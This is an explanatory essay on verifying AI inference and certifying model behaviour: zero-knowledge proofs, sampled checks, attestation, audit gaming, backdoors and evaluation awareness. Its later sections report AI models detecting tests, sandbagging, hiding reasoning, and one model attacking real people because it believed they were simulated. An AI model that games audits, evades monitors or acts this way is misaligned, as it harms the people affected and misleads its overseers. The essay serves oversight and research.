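Sable proves 4,096 tokens of the Qwen2.5 model in 92.5 seconds on one chip, which is 41 to 50 times as long as it takes to compute them. Proving 10,000 requests of that length a day would take 257 chip-hours and cost the agency about $640. Each proof is 135 MiB, about seven times the size of FlashProve's.

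The larger obstacle is that Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that someone who collected about 20,000 of them could reconstruct a secret model, and the agency would produce that many in two days. Sable therefore suits models with published weights, or an auditor who is allowed to see the weights.

### Random checks with a tolerance

Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next in the same month as FlashProve. The company goes on serving its ordinary floating-point model and proves only a random sample of the work:

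1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule.
2. While the model answers, software records the inputs and outputs of each block of the calculation, such as one matrix multiplication.
3. When the answer is complete, the company commits to the whole record, and a hash of that commitment determines which blocks to check.
4. The company proves in zero knowledge that each chosen block's output follows from its recorded inputs, within a margin for rounding.

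Each check starts from the inputs the server used, so rounding differences cannot build up across the model, and the margin only has to cover the rounding in one step. In tests on five models, Song found no false alarms in about 1.85 million blocks.

The number of checks depends on how much wrong work the proof tolerates. Song's default is one half. If half or more of the work is wrong, a random check lands on correct work with a probability of at most 1/2, and 105 checks all do so with a probability of at most 2<sup>−105</sup>. A dishonest company could try again, however. By changing a random number in its commitment it would get a different sample, and it could keep trying until the sample happened to miss everything it had altered. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts, about 18 billion billion, over the life of the service:

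2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>

The chance of success is about one in two trillion. In general the number of checks is

*k* = ln(*Q*/*ε*) / −ln(1 − *s*)

rounded up, where *Q* is the number of attempts, *ε* is the error allowed and *s* is the tolerated share. Song applies 105 checks separately to reading the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens, which makes 315 in all.

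Song says openly that with these settings a company may skip just under half of the work in one of these groups, or substitute just under half of the tokens, on every answer, and still have its proofs accepted. That is where the guarantee ends. The checks still catch large alterations on nearly every attempt, so whether a smaller one gets through depends on how often the company can retry:

| Share of the work altered | Chance that 105 checks all miss it | Attempts needed on average |
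|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 in 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| 30 percent | 1 in 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| 10 percent | 1 in 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 1 percent | 35 percent | 3 |

Retrying could be quick. Song reports that a similar attack on another sampled proof system took 12.5 milliseconds per attempt, and at that speed 64,000 attempts would take 13 minutes. An outside source of randomness would prevent most of these retries. A regulator could supply a random number after the company had committed to its record, much as an independent organisation would draw the seed in Kroll and colleagues' visa lottery. Song offers a mode that uses outside randomness, with 51 checks in each group and a weaker bound on the error.

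Song chose the tolerance to catch cost-cutting. If a company uses a cheaper model or skips layers, a large part of the calculation is wrong, and the checks detect this. In the agency's case, the most damaging change is small. If the company replaced a single decisive token in a 300-token reply, all 105 token checks would miss it about 70 percent of the time on the first attempt. Song lists tampering on this scale among the things the system does not protect against. Lowering the tolerance to one tenth would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much proving work, and the guarantee would still allow for almost 30 altered tokens in 300.

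The company could also exploit randomness in how the model picks its answer. If the model gives "refuse" a 20 percent probability, a company that can redraw its own random number will need five tries on average to get a refusal. Song leaves this problem out of scope too. The agency could prevent it by always taking the most probable token, which a body deciding legal entitlements should probably do anyway.

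FlashProve-Next is also further from practical use than FlashProve. The largest model for which Song has proved a full answer at one of the intended settings has 0.6 billion weights. That proof took 450 seconds on a graphics chip. In total, proving took about 103 times as long as generating the answer, so Song suggests proving a random 1 percent of answers after the company has committed to all of them.

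For the agency, that would mean 100 proofs a day. A company that cheated on 300 claims would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99<sup>300</sup>) of escaping detection. But any one claimant would have a 99 percent chance of having no proof. The agency could also ask for proofs of disputed claims, if the company had kept the records.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the full proof with random checks of a committed record. This cuts the company's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. Like Song's method, this one can miss a small change.

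### Running the model again

An auditor who holds the model's weights can rerun the model instead of relying on a proof of inference. But two honest runs can differ because of rounding. DiFR, a method by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, uses the same random seed in both runs, so an honest server should nearly always choose the same tokens as the auditor. It can also compare compressed snapshots of the model's internal values. Song reports that DiFR distinguishes the full model from a copy compressed to four bits with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

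*TOPLOC* (Ong and Ferrante, 2025) has the server store a short fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. The fingerprint for 1,024 new tokens is about 8 KB, while FlashProve's proof is 19 MB. The auditor recomputes the values and compares them with the fingerprint, which takes much less time than the original run and tolerates differences between chips.

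Recomputation takes so much less computing power than a cryptographic proof that a court or regulator with the power to demand the weights would have little reason to insist on a proof. The auditor also needs the full text and, for some methods, the random seed. The claimant has neither the weights nor the right to demand them, so a proof helps because checking it requires no special access.

Outsiders without the weights can also test a model's identity statistically. They send the same prompts many times to the company's service and to a trusted copy of the model, then test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. They need only ordinary access from the company. However, Song reports that one such method, model equality testing, fails when the company substitutes another model for 20 percent of requests or fewer. If one claim file in ten has a foreign address and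 the company sends only those files to a cheaper model, the test would miss the substitution. Even when the test works, it applies to the service as a whole and cannot show which model decided a particular claim.

### What the proof establishes for the claimant

If the company had served the whole-number model and attached a FlashProve proof to the refusal, a valid proof would establish this sentence:

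*The weights sealed in commitment M, run in whole-number arithmetic on exactly this text, give "refuse" as the most probable next token.*

As with the reference value for a protected machine, the claimant has to get *M* from a source other than the company, such as the official gazette in which the agency announced its approved model. Even a commitment to a model of the advertised size guarantees little about quality. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a company fills much of a large model with zeros or other trivial values to cut its running costs, while every proof remains valid. Somebody therefore has to test the model sealed in *M*.

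"Exactly this text" means everything the model read, including the agency's instructions. FlashProve keeps the weights secret but not the text, so the claimant could read any line that told the model to take extra care with foreign documents. If the company removed that line before showing the claimant the text, the proof would no longer match it. FlashProve-Next can keep such instructions hidden, and the claimant would learn only that the company used the instructions it had committed to.

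Song describes the proof as guaranteeing possession of a correct calculation, whichever chip did it. That is enough for the claimant, who loses nothing if a different server produced the same answer.

The same kind of proof could cover the passport test, in which the company reruns one claim with each nationality on the form. At FlashProve's batch speed, proving all 200 answers would take about half an hour on one chip. Only the company holds the weights needed to produce these proofs, so a claimant would need its cooperation or a court order.

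## Certifying that a model passed a test

A proof of inference can tie the refusal to one committed model, but this helps the claimant little unless somebody has established how that model treats people. Parliament banned a kind of conduct, and a hash that identifies the model's file doesn't show whether the model engages in it. Researchers noticed this gap long before governments bought language models, and proposed attesting the properties of software directly. For AI models, the property is usually a score on a test.

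### Properties instead of exact files

In 2004, attestation relied on a security chip that reported a hash of every program a computer had started. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues, 2004) describes three faults in this approach. The verifier needs a list of every acceptable combination of programs, the report exposes everything the machine runs, and a verifier who expects one vendor's hash will reject a rival's program that is just as safe. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) adds that users install patches in different combinations, so a program with 20 optional patches can exist in more than a million versions, each with its own hash.

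The benefits agency would have the same problem. Every bug fix or reworded system prompt would change the measurement, but the agency only wants to know whether the system still ignores nationality.

Poritz and colleagues, who worked at IBM, put a go-between called a verification proxy between the two sides:

1. The agency sends the proxy a random number and a list of the certifiers it trusts.
2. The proxy asks the company's machine for its signed measurements.
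3. The proxy looks for certificates in which one of those certifiers has declared that software with these hashes has a certain property.
4. The proxy signs the list of properties and sends it to the agency, without the hashes.

The agency has to trust the proxy, so the proxy attests its own exact software in the ordinary way. This is practical because only a few approved versions of the proxy would exist.

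The certifier vouches that a measurement corresponds to a property. Poritz and colleagues suggest that the certifier could be the software's maker, an authority that has evaluated the software, or the machine's owner. They note that a customer may trust a distributor to say which files belong to a product but not whether the product is secure. If the agency accepts the company as certifier, the agency receives only the company's signed promise. If it requires a public laboratory instead, the evidence is only as good as the laboratory's methods, which the protocol does not check.

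Haldar and colleagues replaced the certifier's opinion with a program that examines other programs. Their trusted virtual machine runs software written in a portable language such as Java. It can inspect the software's structure, monitor it as it runs, and carry out an analysis that the remote party sends. For example, it could confirm that a program can only reach the network through a restricted interface. They wrote that cryptography "is good at certifying entities" but "not suitable for certifying behavior". In their design, a signed hash identifies the virtual machine, whose analysis supports the claim about the program's behaviour.

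Such a machine could check that the company's serving software never queries the residence register. It could not check the weights in this way, so a certifier who wants to know how the model treats foreigners has to give it cases and look at the answers.

### Test scores that outsiders can check

If the company announces that its model decided 97 percent of test cases correctly, the agency can't tell whether the company ran the test, or ran it on the model it sells. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed a remedy. The company publishes a hash of its weights and, for every test case, a zero-knowledge proof that weights with this hash gave the stated answer. Anyone can then compute the score:

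accuracy = (number of cases where *f*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) / *N*

Here *f* is the model, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a test case, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the correct answer, and *N* is the number of cases. When the model later decides a real claim, a proof of inference with the same hash shows that the tested model decided it.

The largest language model in their trials had 250,000 weights, and one proof took 2,781 seconds. Proving a 500-question test with one-word answers would have taken 16 days if the proofs ran one after another. Proving has since become much faster, and FlashProve could prove a test of 10,000 short cases on a far larger model in about a day.

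The company must also choose whether to publish the proofs for all the cases, which reveal the model's answers, or one combined proof that reveals only the score. South and colleagues point out that the full set lets others look for problems the test's designers did not consider. For example, a face recognition system may have a good overall score and still do much better on white and male faces. With the full set, a claimants' association could count wrong refusals by nationality. The company might object that rivals could train a copy of its model on the answers, so a parliament that wanted this scrutiny would have to require the company to publish the full set.

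### Running the test in protected hardware

*Attestable Audits* uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) instead of zero-knowledge proofs. The auditor sends an encrypted test to a fresh TEE, and the company sends its encrypted weights. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data to a single result. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that the weights match the tested ones, then signs a statement linking the customer's prompt, the answer and the test result. Neither side sees the other's secrets, so the company cannot study the questions.

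The researchers tried this on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. Most of that 48-fold difference came from running the model on an ordinary processor, since the protection only doubled the cost. They expect a version on protected AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use.

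The design allows a company to test a compressed model and deploy the original, with a signed statement that the compressed model came from the original. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly and the original 58.9 percent. This gap is a reason for the agency to refuse the arrangement and require the tested and deployed models to have the same hash.

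*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) applies the 2004 idea more directly. It aims to let a developer prove the make-up of its training data, such as the proportion of women, without handing the data over. The verifier first trains a classifier to infer the proportion from the model's weights. When that estimate is too unreliable, two independent servers together compute the proportion and repeat the model's training, without either seeing the data.

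Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) moved such measurements into a TEE with a system called Laminator. Many developers publish model cards, short documents that describe how they trained a model and how well it performs, but readers have to take these on trust. With Laminator, a small program inside the TEE loads the model and the test data, calculates the score and signs it, and the result becomes an entry on the card. The researchers tried it on small models that predicted income from census records, estimated age from photographs and classified film reviews. Attesting a model's accuracy added at most 0.35 percent to the time the test took.

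Laminator still needs certifiers to vouch that the test data suit the task and that each measuring program calculates what its name suggests. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the list of approved programs into the verifier's software. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation guarantees which computation ran, but not that it was correct.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, extended the approach to large language models on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, often in random order, and an attacker could change a record after the program had hashed the file. Their system therefore hashes each record as it arrives and multiplies the hashes together:

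*F* = *h*(*d*<sub>1</sub>, 1) × *h*(*d*<sub>2</sub>, 2) × … × *h*(*d*<sub>*n*</sub>, *n*)

Here *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the record in position *i*, *h* is a hash function that gives a number, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The order in which the records arrive doesn't affect the product, but altering a record or swapping the positions of two records changes it. For a test score, the TEE signs hashes of the model, the tokenizer, the test data and the score, together with the chip's own report. On a general knowledge test, this added between 1 and 11 percent to the running time, depending on the model and whether the data fitted in memory. The security analysis doesn't cover attacks on the memory bus, such as TEE.fail.

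| Work | How outsiders check the score | Largest language model tried | Who holds the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | 250,000 weights | Everyone |
| *Attestable Audits* | TEE report | 8 billion weights, compressed | The auditor, who can keep it secret |
| Duddu and colleagues (Laminator) | TEE report | 2 million weights | The company |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | TEE and AI chip reports | 8 billion weights | Everyone, in the trials |

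In three of the four, the company can see the test before it finishes the model.

### Passing a test known in advance

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a dishonest company could obtain a valid certificate that its model was over 99 percent accurate on the audit data, although the model was less than 30 percent accurate on new cases from the same source. The experiments used yes-or-no questions, on which random guessing would be about 50 percent accurate.

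The results for fairness were similar. The model gave favourable answers to men and women at almost the same rate on the audit data, but on new cases one sex received nearly all the favourable answers. A benefits model could likewise grant equal proportions of claims from foreigners and citizens during the audit and then refuse almost every foreigner.

The cryptographic commitment was binding, the proof was valid, and the company could later prove that it used the certified model for every decision. Proving that it had followed its declared training procedure would not have exposed the deception, and standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not reliably expose it. The company did not need to know the whole test for the deception to work.

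Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly exposed to the attack. Three were vulnerable as designed. Another three did not specify when the company sees the test data, but their designers suggested using public datasets, which would make them vulnerable too. The remaining three resisted the attack, though their proofs covered only the cases tested.

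The evidence is strongest for decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of questions. Luck and colleagues proved mathematically that the deception works on them and demonstrated it on six datasets, including records of credit, employment and crime. Their experiments with neural networks are preliminary, and they did not test a large language model. But the flaw comes from the order of events, so it doesn't depend on the type of model.

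A zero-knowledge proof of a test score establishes a statement about one set of cases *S*:

*The committed model meets the standard on S.*

The agency wants to know something else:

*The committed model would meet the standard on new cases from the same source as S.*

The statement about *S* is good evidence for the statement about new cases only if the company finalized the model without knowing *S*, just as an exam is a good test only if the candidate hasn't seen the questions. Luck and colleagues note that a company buying a model usually shows the seller the audit data, and nothing forces the seller to finalize the model before seeing it.

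Keeping the test secret, as *Attestable Audits* allows, also prevents this, but only while it stays secret. An employee of the auditor could leak the questions, or the company could extract them by attacking the hardware. If the auditor used the same questions every year, one leak would spoil every later audit.

### Commit first, then draw the cases

The repair is to change the order, just as the agency has to commit to its rule before it sees any claims. The protocol that Luck and colleagues propose has three steps:

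1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws new test cases at random and sends them to the company.
3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on those cases.

The company cannot prepare the model for test cases that are drawn after it makes the commitment. Luck and colleagues prove that committing first works with any sound commitment method and any sound proof system, so designers could repair some of the vulnerable schemes by using their existing proofs in the last step. In Liang and colleagues' proof for language models, the company already commits before an auditor chooses the texts.

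The commitment should cover the whole serving system, or the company could add a new filter after the test. The test cases also have to be new. If the auditor draws 3,000 questions from a public benchmark of 14,000, the company could have prepared for all 14,000 before committing. For the same reason, the auditor cannot reuse cases the company has seen.

This makes auditing a continuing expense. Luck and colleagues suggest gathering new data for each audit, using further cryptography to hide the test from the company, or auditing the questions that real users send. The benefits agency has a steady supply of real claims. At the end of each month, a court could draw a random sample from the committed decisions, and caseworkers could decide those claims again without seeing the model's answers. This would catch a bad model only after it had refused people, so the agency would also need to test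 the model before using it.

Drawing the test cases later does not work for every property. One of the vulnerable schemes certifies that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, and it uses no test cases. Luck and colleagues leave open how to repair it.

### What a clean test establishes

Even an honest test covers only a sample, so the true error rate may be higher than the measured one. Suppose the agency will accept an error rate of *t*. Luck and colleagues let the model pass if its measured error rate is at most *t* + *δ*, where *δ* is a margin for chance. The agency can then conclude that the true rate is at most *t* + 2*δ*. The probability that a worse model passes is no more than

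2*e*<sup>−2*nδ*²</sup>

where *n* is the number of test cases. With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.0007. But if the agency accepts an error rate of 1 percent, a model that passes could still be wrong in 5 percent of cases, which is 500 claims a day if the agency decides 10,000. Cutting the margin to 1 point lowers that to 3 percent, but takes 40,000 cases.

A test that finds no errors at all supports a tighter conclusion. If a model decides a fraction *p* of cases wrongly, the chance that it gets *n* random cases right is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this gives

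0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05

A model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases has only about a 5 percent chance of getting 3,000 fresh cases all right. If a model does so, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.1 percent. At that rate, a model deciding 10,000 claims a day could still make about 3,650 wrong decisions a year.

As a rule of thumb, a model that makes no errors on a test could still have an error rate as high as 3 divided by the number of cases. The table shows what this means for the agency if a caseworker needs 20 minutes to work out the right answer to each case.

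| Fresh cases without an error | Wrong decisions still possible in a million | Caseworkers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 100 | 10,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 10 | 100,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 hours |

The passport test takes much less work because nobody needs to know the right answer. Running it on three million claims would take computing time but no caseworkers' time. However, it would still miss proxies such as foreign bank accounts.

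The 95 percent figure also assumes that the company takes the test once. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 cases has a one in 20 chance of passing a 3,000-case test. If the company submitted 20 slightly different versions with that error rate, the chance that at least one passed would be 64 percent. Good models sometimes need a second attempt too, since one that is wrong only once in 10,000 cases still has about a 26 percent chance of making an error in the test. The auditor could instead allow one error in about 4,740 cases, which supports the same conclusion. Whatever the standard, a public log should list every model the company submits, including those that fail.

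An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for a small group. If 2 percent of claimants have foreign passports, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. Even if the auditor finds no errors in those 60 cases, the error rate for foreigners could still be nearly 5 percent, 50 times the limit for claimants as a whole. To establish the same 0.1 percent limit for foreigners, the auditor would have to sample 3,000 of their claims.

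All these figures apply only to claims that resemble the ones in the sample. If parliament changes the rules on rent, or many people arrive from a country with unfamiliar documents, the auditor has to draw new cases. Even a large, recent sample can miss failures that appear only in circumstances no test covers.

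## Why a model's behaviour cannot be certified like its code

A test on fresh claims limits how often a model is likely to be wrong about claims of the same kind. Parliament's ban on using nationality reaches further, because it applies to every claim the agency will ever decide. Anyone who wants to certify that the model obeys the ban has to deal with this argument:

1. An attestation covers something finite, such as a file, one computation or one test result.
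2. The ban covers behaviour, which is what the system does with any claim it may meet, under whatever instructions and tools it has at the time.
3. An attestation is therefore evidence about behaviour only if a further argument connects the two.

A model is a fixed calculation, so a company that commits to the weights, the prompt, the sampling rule and the random seed has also fixed the answer to every claim anybody could submit. But this does not reveal the answers, because people can know every line of a program and still not know whether some input makes it do a particular thing. For example, the code of the hash function SHA-256 is public and fits on about a page, yet nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given fingerprint.

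Nor can anyone check every input. FlashProve can handle texts of up to 1,024 tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>5428</sup> possible texts of that length, compared with about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so developers rely on proxies. The missing argument could come from a mathematical proof, an inspection of the weights, tests, or an explanation of how the model works inside.

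### Proving a rule for every input

A proof would be the best way to certify a model's behaviour, because it covers all inputs without trying them. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. This result depends on programs that may run forever, though people sometimes cite it against certifying AI. A network with fixed weights and a maximum text length always finishes and has a finite number of inputs, so in principle a computer could settle any precise question about it. The obstacle is the time this would take.

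Many networks consist of units that output their input or zero, whichever is larger. Suppose a tiny model decides claims with a single unit:

*u* = max(0, *m* + 4*f* − 6)

Here *m* is the mismatch between income and rent on a scale from 0 to 10, and *f* is 1 for a foreign passport and 0 otherwise. The model refuses the claim if *u* is greater than 1. A solver checks whether nationality ever changes the result by comparing two copies of the model, one with *f* = 0 and one with *f* = 1. The unit in each copy is either at zero or above it, which makes four combinations. Within each combination the model reduces to linear equations, which computers solve easily. In the combination where the citizen's unit is at zero and the foreigner's is above it, the solver finds an example, *m* = 5, where the citizen's unit gives 0 and the foreigner's gives 3, so the model grants the citizen's claim and refuses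 the foreigner's.

Every extra unit doubles the number of combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a network of this type has an input that breaks a stated rule is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input breaks the rule, but no known method can find such an input, or rule one out, in a reasonable time for every network. Katz and colleagues wrote a solver that avoids examining most of the combinations, and applied it to networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 units and so about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations. One rule required the network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed level whenever an approaching aircraft was distant and much slower.

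NP-completeness describes the worst case, and some much larger networks have proved manageable. In 2022 the annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million weights. But the rule there covered one photograph at a time and required only that slight changes to the picture not change its label. For the agency, the equivalent would be a guarantee about one claim file and its near copies.

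Automated provers are improving quickly and may cope with far larger networks. They would still need a formula to prove. Collision avoidance suits this approach unusually well, because the inputs are five numbers that describe two aircraft and the output is one of five pieces of advice. For parliament's ban, the formula would be the passport test extended to all files:

*r*(*x*) = *r*(*x*′) for every *x*

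When *x* is free text, someone has to define *x*′, the same file with another nationality. If a claimant's letter describes a childhood abroad, it is unclear which sentences should change. "Every *x*" also includes texts that are not claims, such as strings of random characters. A large model will almost certainly treat some pair of these differently, so the formula would be false for reasons that don't matter. Excluding such texts would require a formula for what counts as a genuine claim file.

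Honesty is harder to define formally than fairness. Suppose parliament also required the agency to give honest reasons for refusals, and a claimant's refusal letter cites a mismatch between income and declared rent. A formula might count this reason as honest if removing the mismatch from the file would change the refusal to a grant. But if the claimant was also over the savings limit, the claim would still be refused, and the formula would count a truthful letter as dishonest. The prover would also need a program that finds the mismatch in free text, and the obvious choice is another language model. At best, the proof would then show that the second model, which also makes mistakes, classifies every letter from the first as honest.

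### Triggers that no inspection can find

Inspecting a model's weights for forbidden behaviour can fail however clever the inspector is, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's own test data, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it work out how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants. This kind of hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

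What the theorem guarantees depends on how much the inspector can see:

| What the inspector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to any inputs the inspector chooses | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training | Models trained with random Fourier features, a simple learning method | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |
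| The same | Simple networks with one hidden layer | Finding a fully connected group hidden in a large random network is hard |

In the first case, an inspector without the key has no efficient way to find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. In the other two, there is no efficient way to tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Signed models and signed receipts rest on the same assumption as the first row, so a forum that trusts those signatures has to accept that such backdoors are possible. Goldwasser and colleagues call their findings "decisive negative results towards current forms of accountability in the delegation of learning".

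That judgement is fair if the certificate must guarantee that no input triggers misconduct. An agency could hash a model with a backdoor, attest it and prove all its answers, and every check would succeed. Statistical evidence holds up better, because inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare among ordinary ones. If the benefits model refused foreigners in general, the passport test would still reveal it. The backdoor would matter if a fixer sold claimants a phrase that guarantees a grant, or if somebody inside the agency could mark the files of people they wanted refused. The results for an inspector who has the weights are also about much simpler models than the agency's.

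Goldwasser and colleagues consider several defences that do not depend on finding the backdoor, including proof of training. But for the simple models in the last two rows, the company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers at the start, so the proof would have to show where these numbers came from. An auditor could supply them, or several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest. This resembles the repair for the visa lottery, and it works if the customer buys only computing power. The benefits agency also buys expertise, so the company chooses the training method, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

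The agency could instead train the model a little further to try to break the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based one can survive this. Adding random noise to each input helps only if the agency knows how large the attacker's alterations can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) found a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. In simplified form, suppose the correct answer *f* is a linear function of the input, such as three times a number. Then for any random number *r*,

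*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

A defender who suspects that *x* contains a trigger never shows *x* to the model. If *x* is 7, the defender picks a random number, say 20, and adds it to *x* to get 27. The model returns 81 for 27 and 60 for 20, and the defender subtracts to get 21, the answer for 7. Both inputs look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger. Repeating this with other random numbers reduces the effect of ordinary errors.

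The method depends on the correct answers following a known mathematical pattern. It would work for a benefit that falls by a fixed share of income, but a few lines of ordinary code can calculate that benefit. The agency bought a language model to read contracts and letters, and nobody knows how to add a random amount to a rental contract and then remove its effect from the decision.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. For example, an attacker might label claims that contain a certain pattern "grant" so that the model learns the pattern. Kaneko proves that no such pattern can be both easy to install and impossible to recover, because a defender with the weights and the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the pattern is too hard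 to learn, the attacker cannot install it either.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. With a secret key that made the pattern hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which in practice come from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigating an incident. A trigger that nobody has used yet leaves no examples. The proof also leaves out attackers who control the random numbers or write directly to the weights, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attackers do. The proof would help the agency against an outsider who slipped false decisions into the training data, but it does not cover the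 benefits company, which controls the whole process.

Most companies have no motive to plant a backdoor, so ordinary bias is probably the more common fault. But a certificate is not supposed to rely on the company's good intentions.

### Models that recognise tests

Drawing fresh test cases after the company has committed to its model stops the company from preparing for them, but the model can still act differently when a case looks like a test. Software can be designed to do this. Xie and colleagues describe relays for AI requests that alter answers only after a chosen keyword or a certain number of requests, so an auditor who sends a limited set of probes sees nothing wrong. A language model may also learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use during training, without anyone intending it.

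The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to an institute figure cited in the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of its runs in one pre-release test.

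This figure comes from a single test and measures how often the model considered whether it was being tested. It does not measure how often the model concluded that it was, or how often that conclusion changed its behaviour. A model could consider the possibility every time and still behave the same way in real use.

Anthropic's own figure is closer to what a regulator needs. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little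 estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour, which a parliament would want to know. If the benefits model refused 5 percent more foreigners when nothing suggested a test, the certified error rate would be wrong by that amount.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better, as one would expect, when they know somebody is checking. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being graded, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models, but the rate of misconduct they measured did not match the rate in real use.

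Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. A test therefore fails to predict real conduct when a model behaves well because it suspects a test, or when it behaves badly in a real situation because it believes the situation is simulated.

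More realistic tests would reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup from April 2026 in which none of the tested models could reliably tell the runs from real use. But OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and newer models have come out since April. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

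A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that models could do this to improve their chances of deployment or to face less monitoring, and that current ways of measuring test awareness are imperfect. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection, including how well it notices tests and controls what appears in its written reasoning, and using this to decide how much to trust a clean result. A very capable model would then need stronger evidence than a weak one to earn the same certificate.

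The benefits agency is better placed than a laboratory that tests for sabotage. If a court draws its monthly sample from claims the model has already decided, the model had no test to detect when it decided them. The model is also fairly unlikely to detect the passport test, because each run receives only one version of the file.

A model can more easily recognise tests run before purchase. The agency could build these tests from old claims with the names removed. OpenAI does something similar with real conversations, and found that errors in simulated tool replies can reveal that a setting is artificial. An imitation of the residence register that returned implausible addresses could have the same effect.

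### Reading what happens inside the model

If a model's answers are unreliable evidence, an auditor with access could read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but that reasoning may be incomplete. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their written reasoning, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

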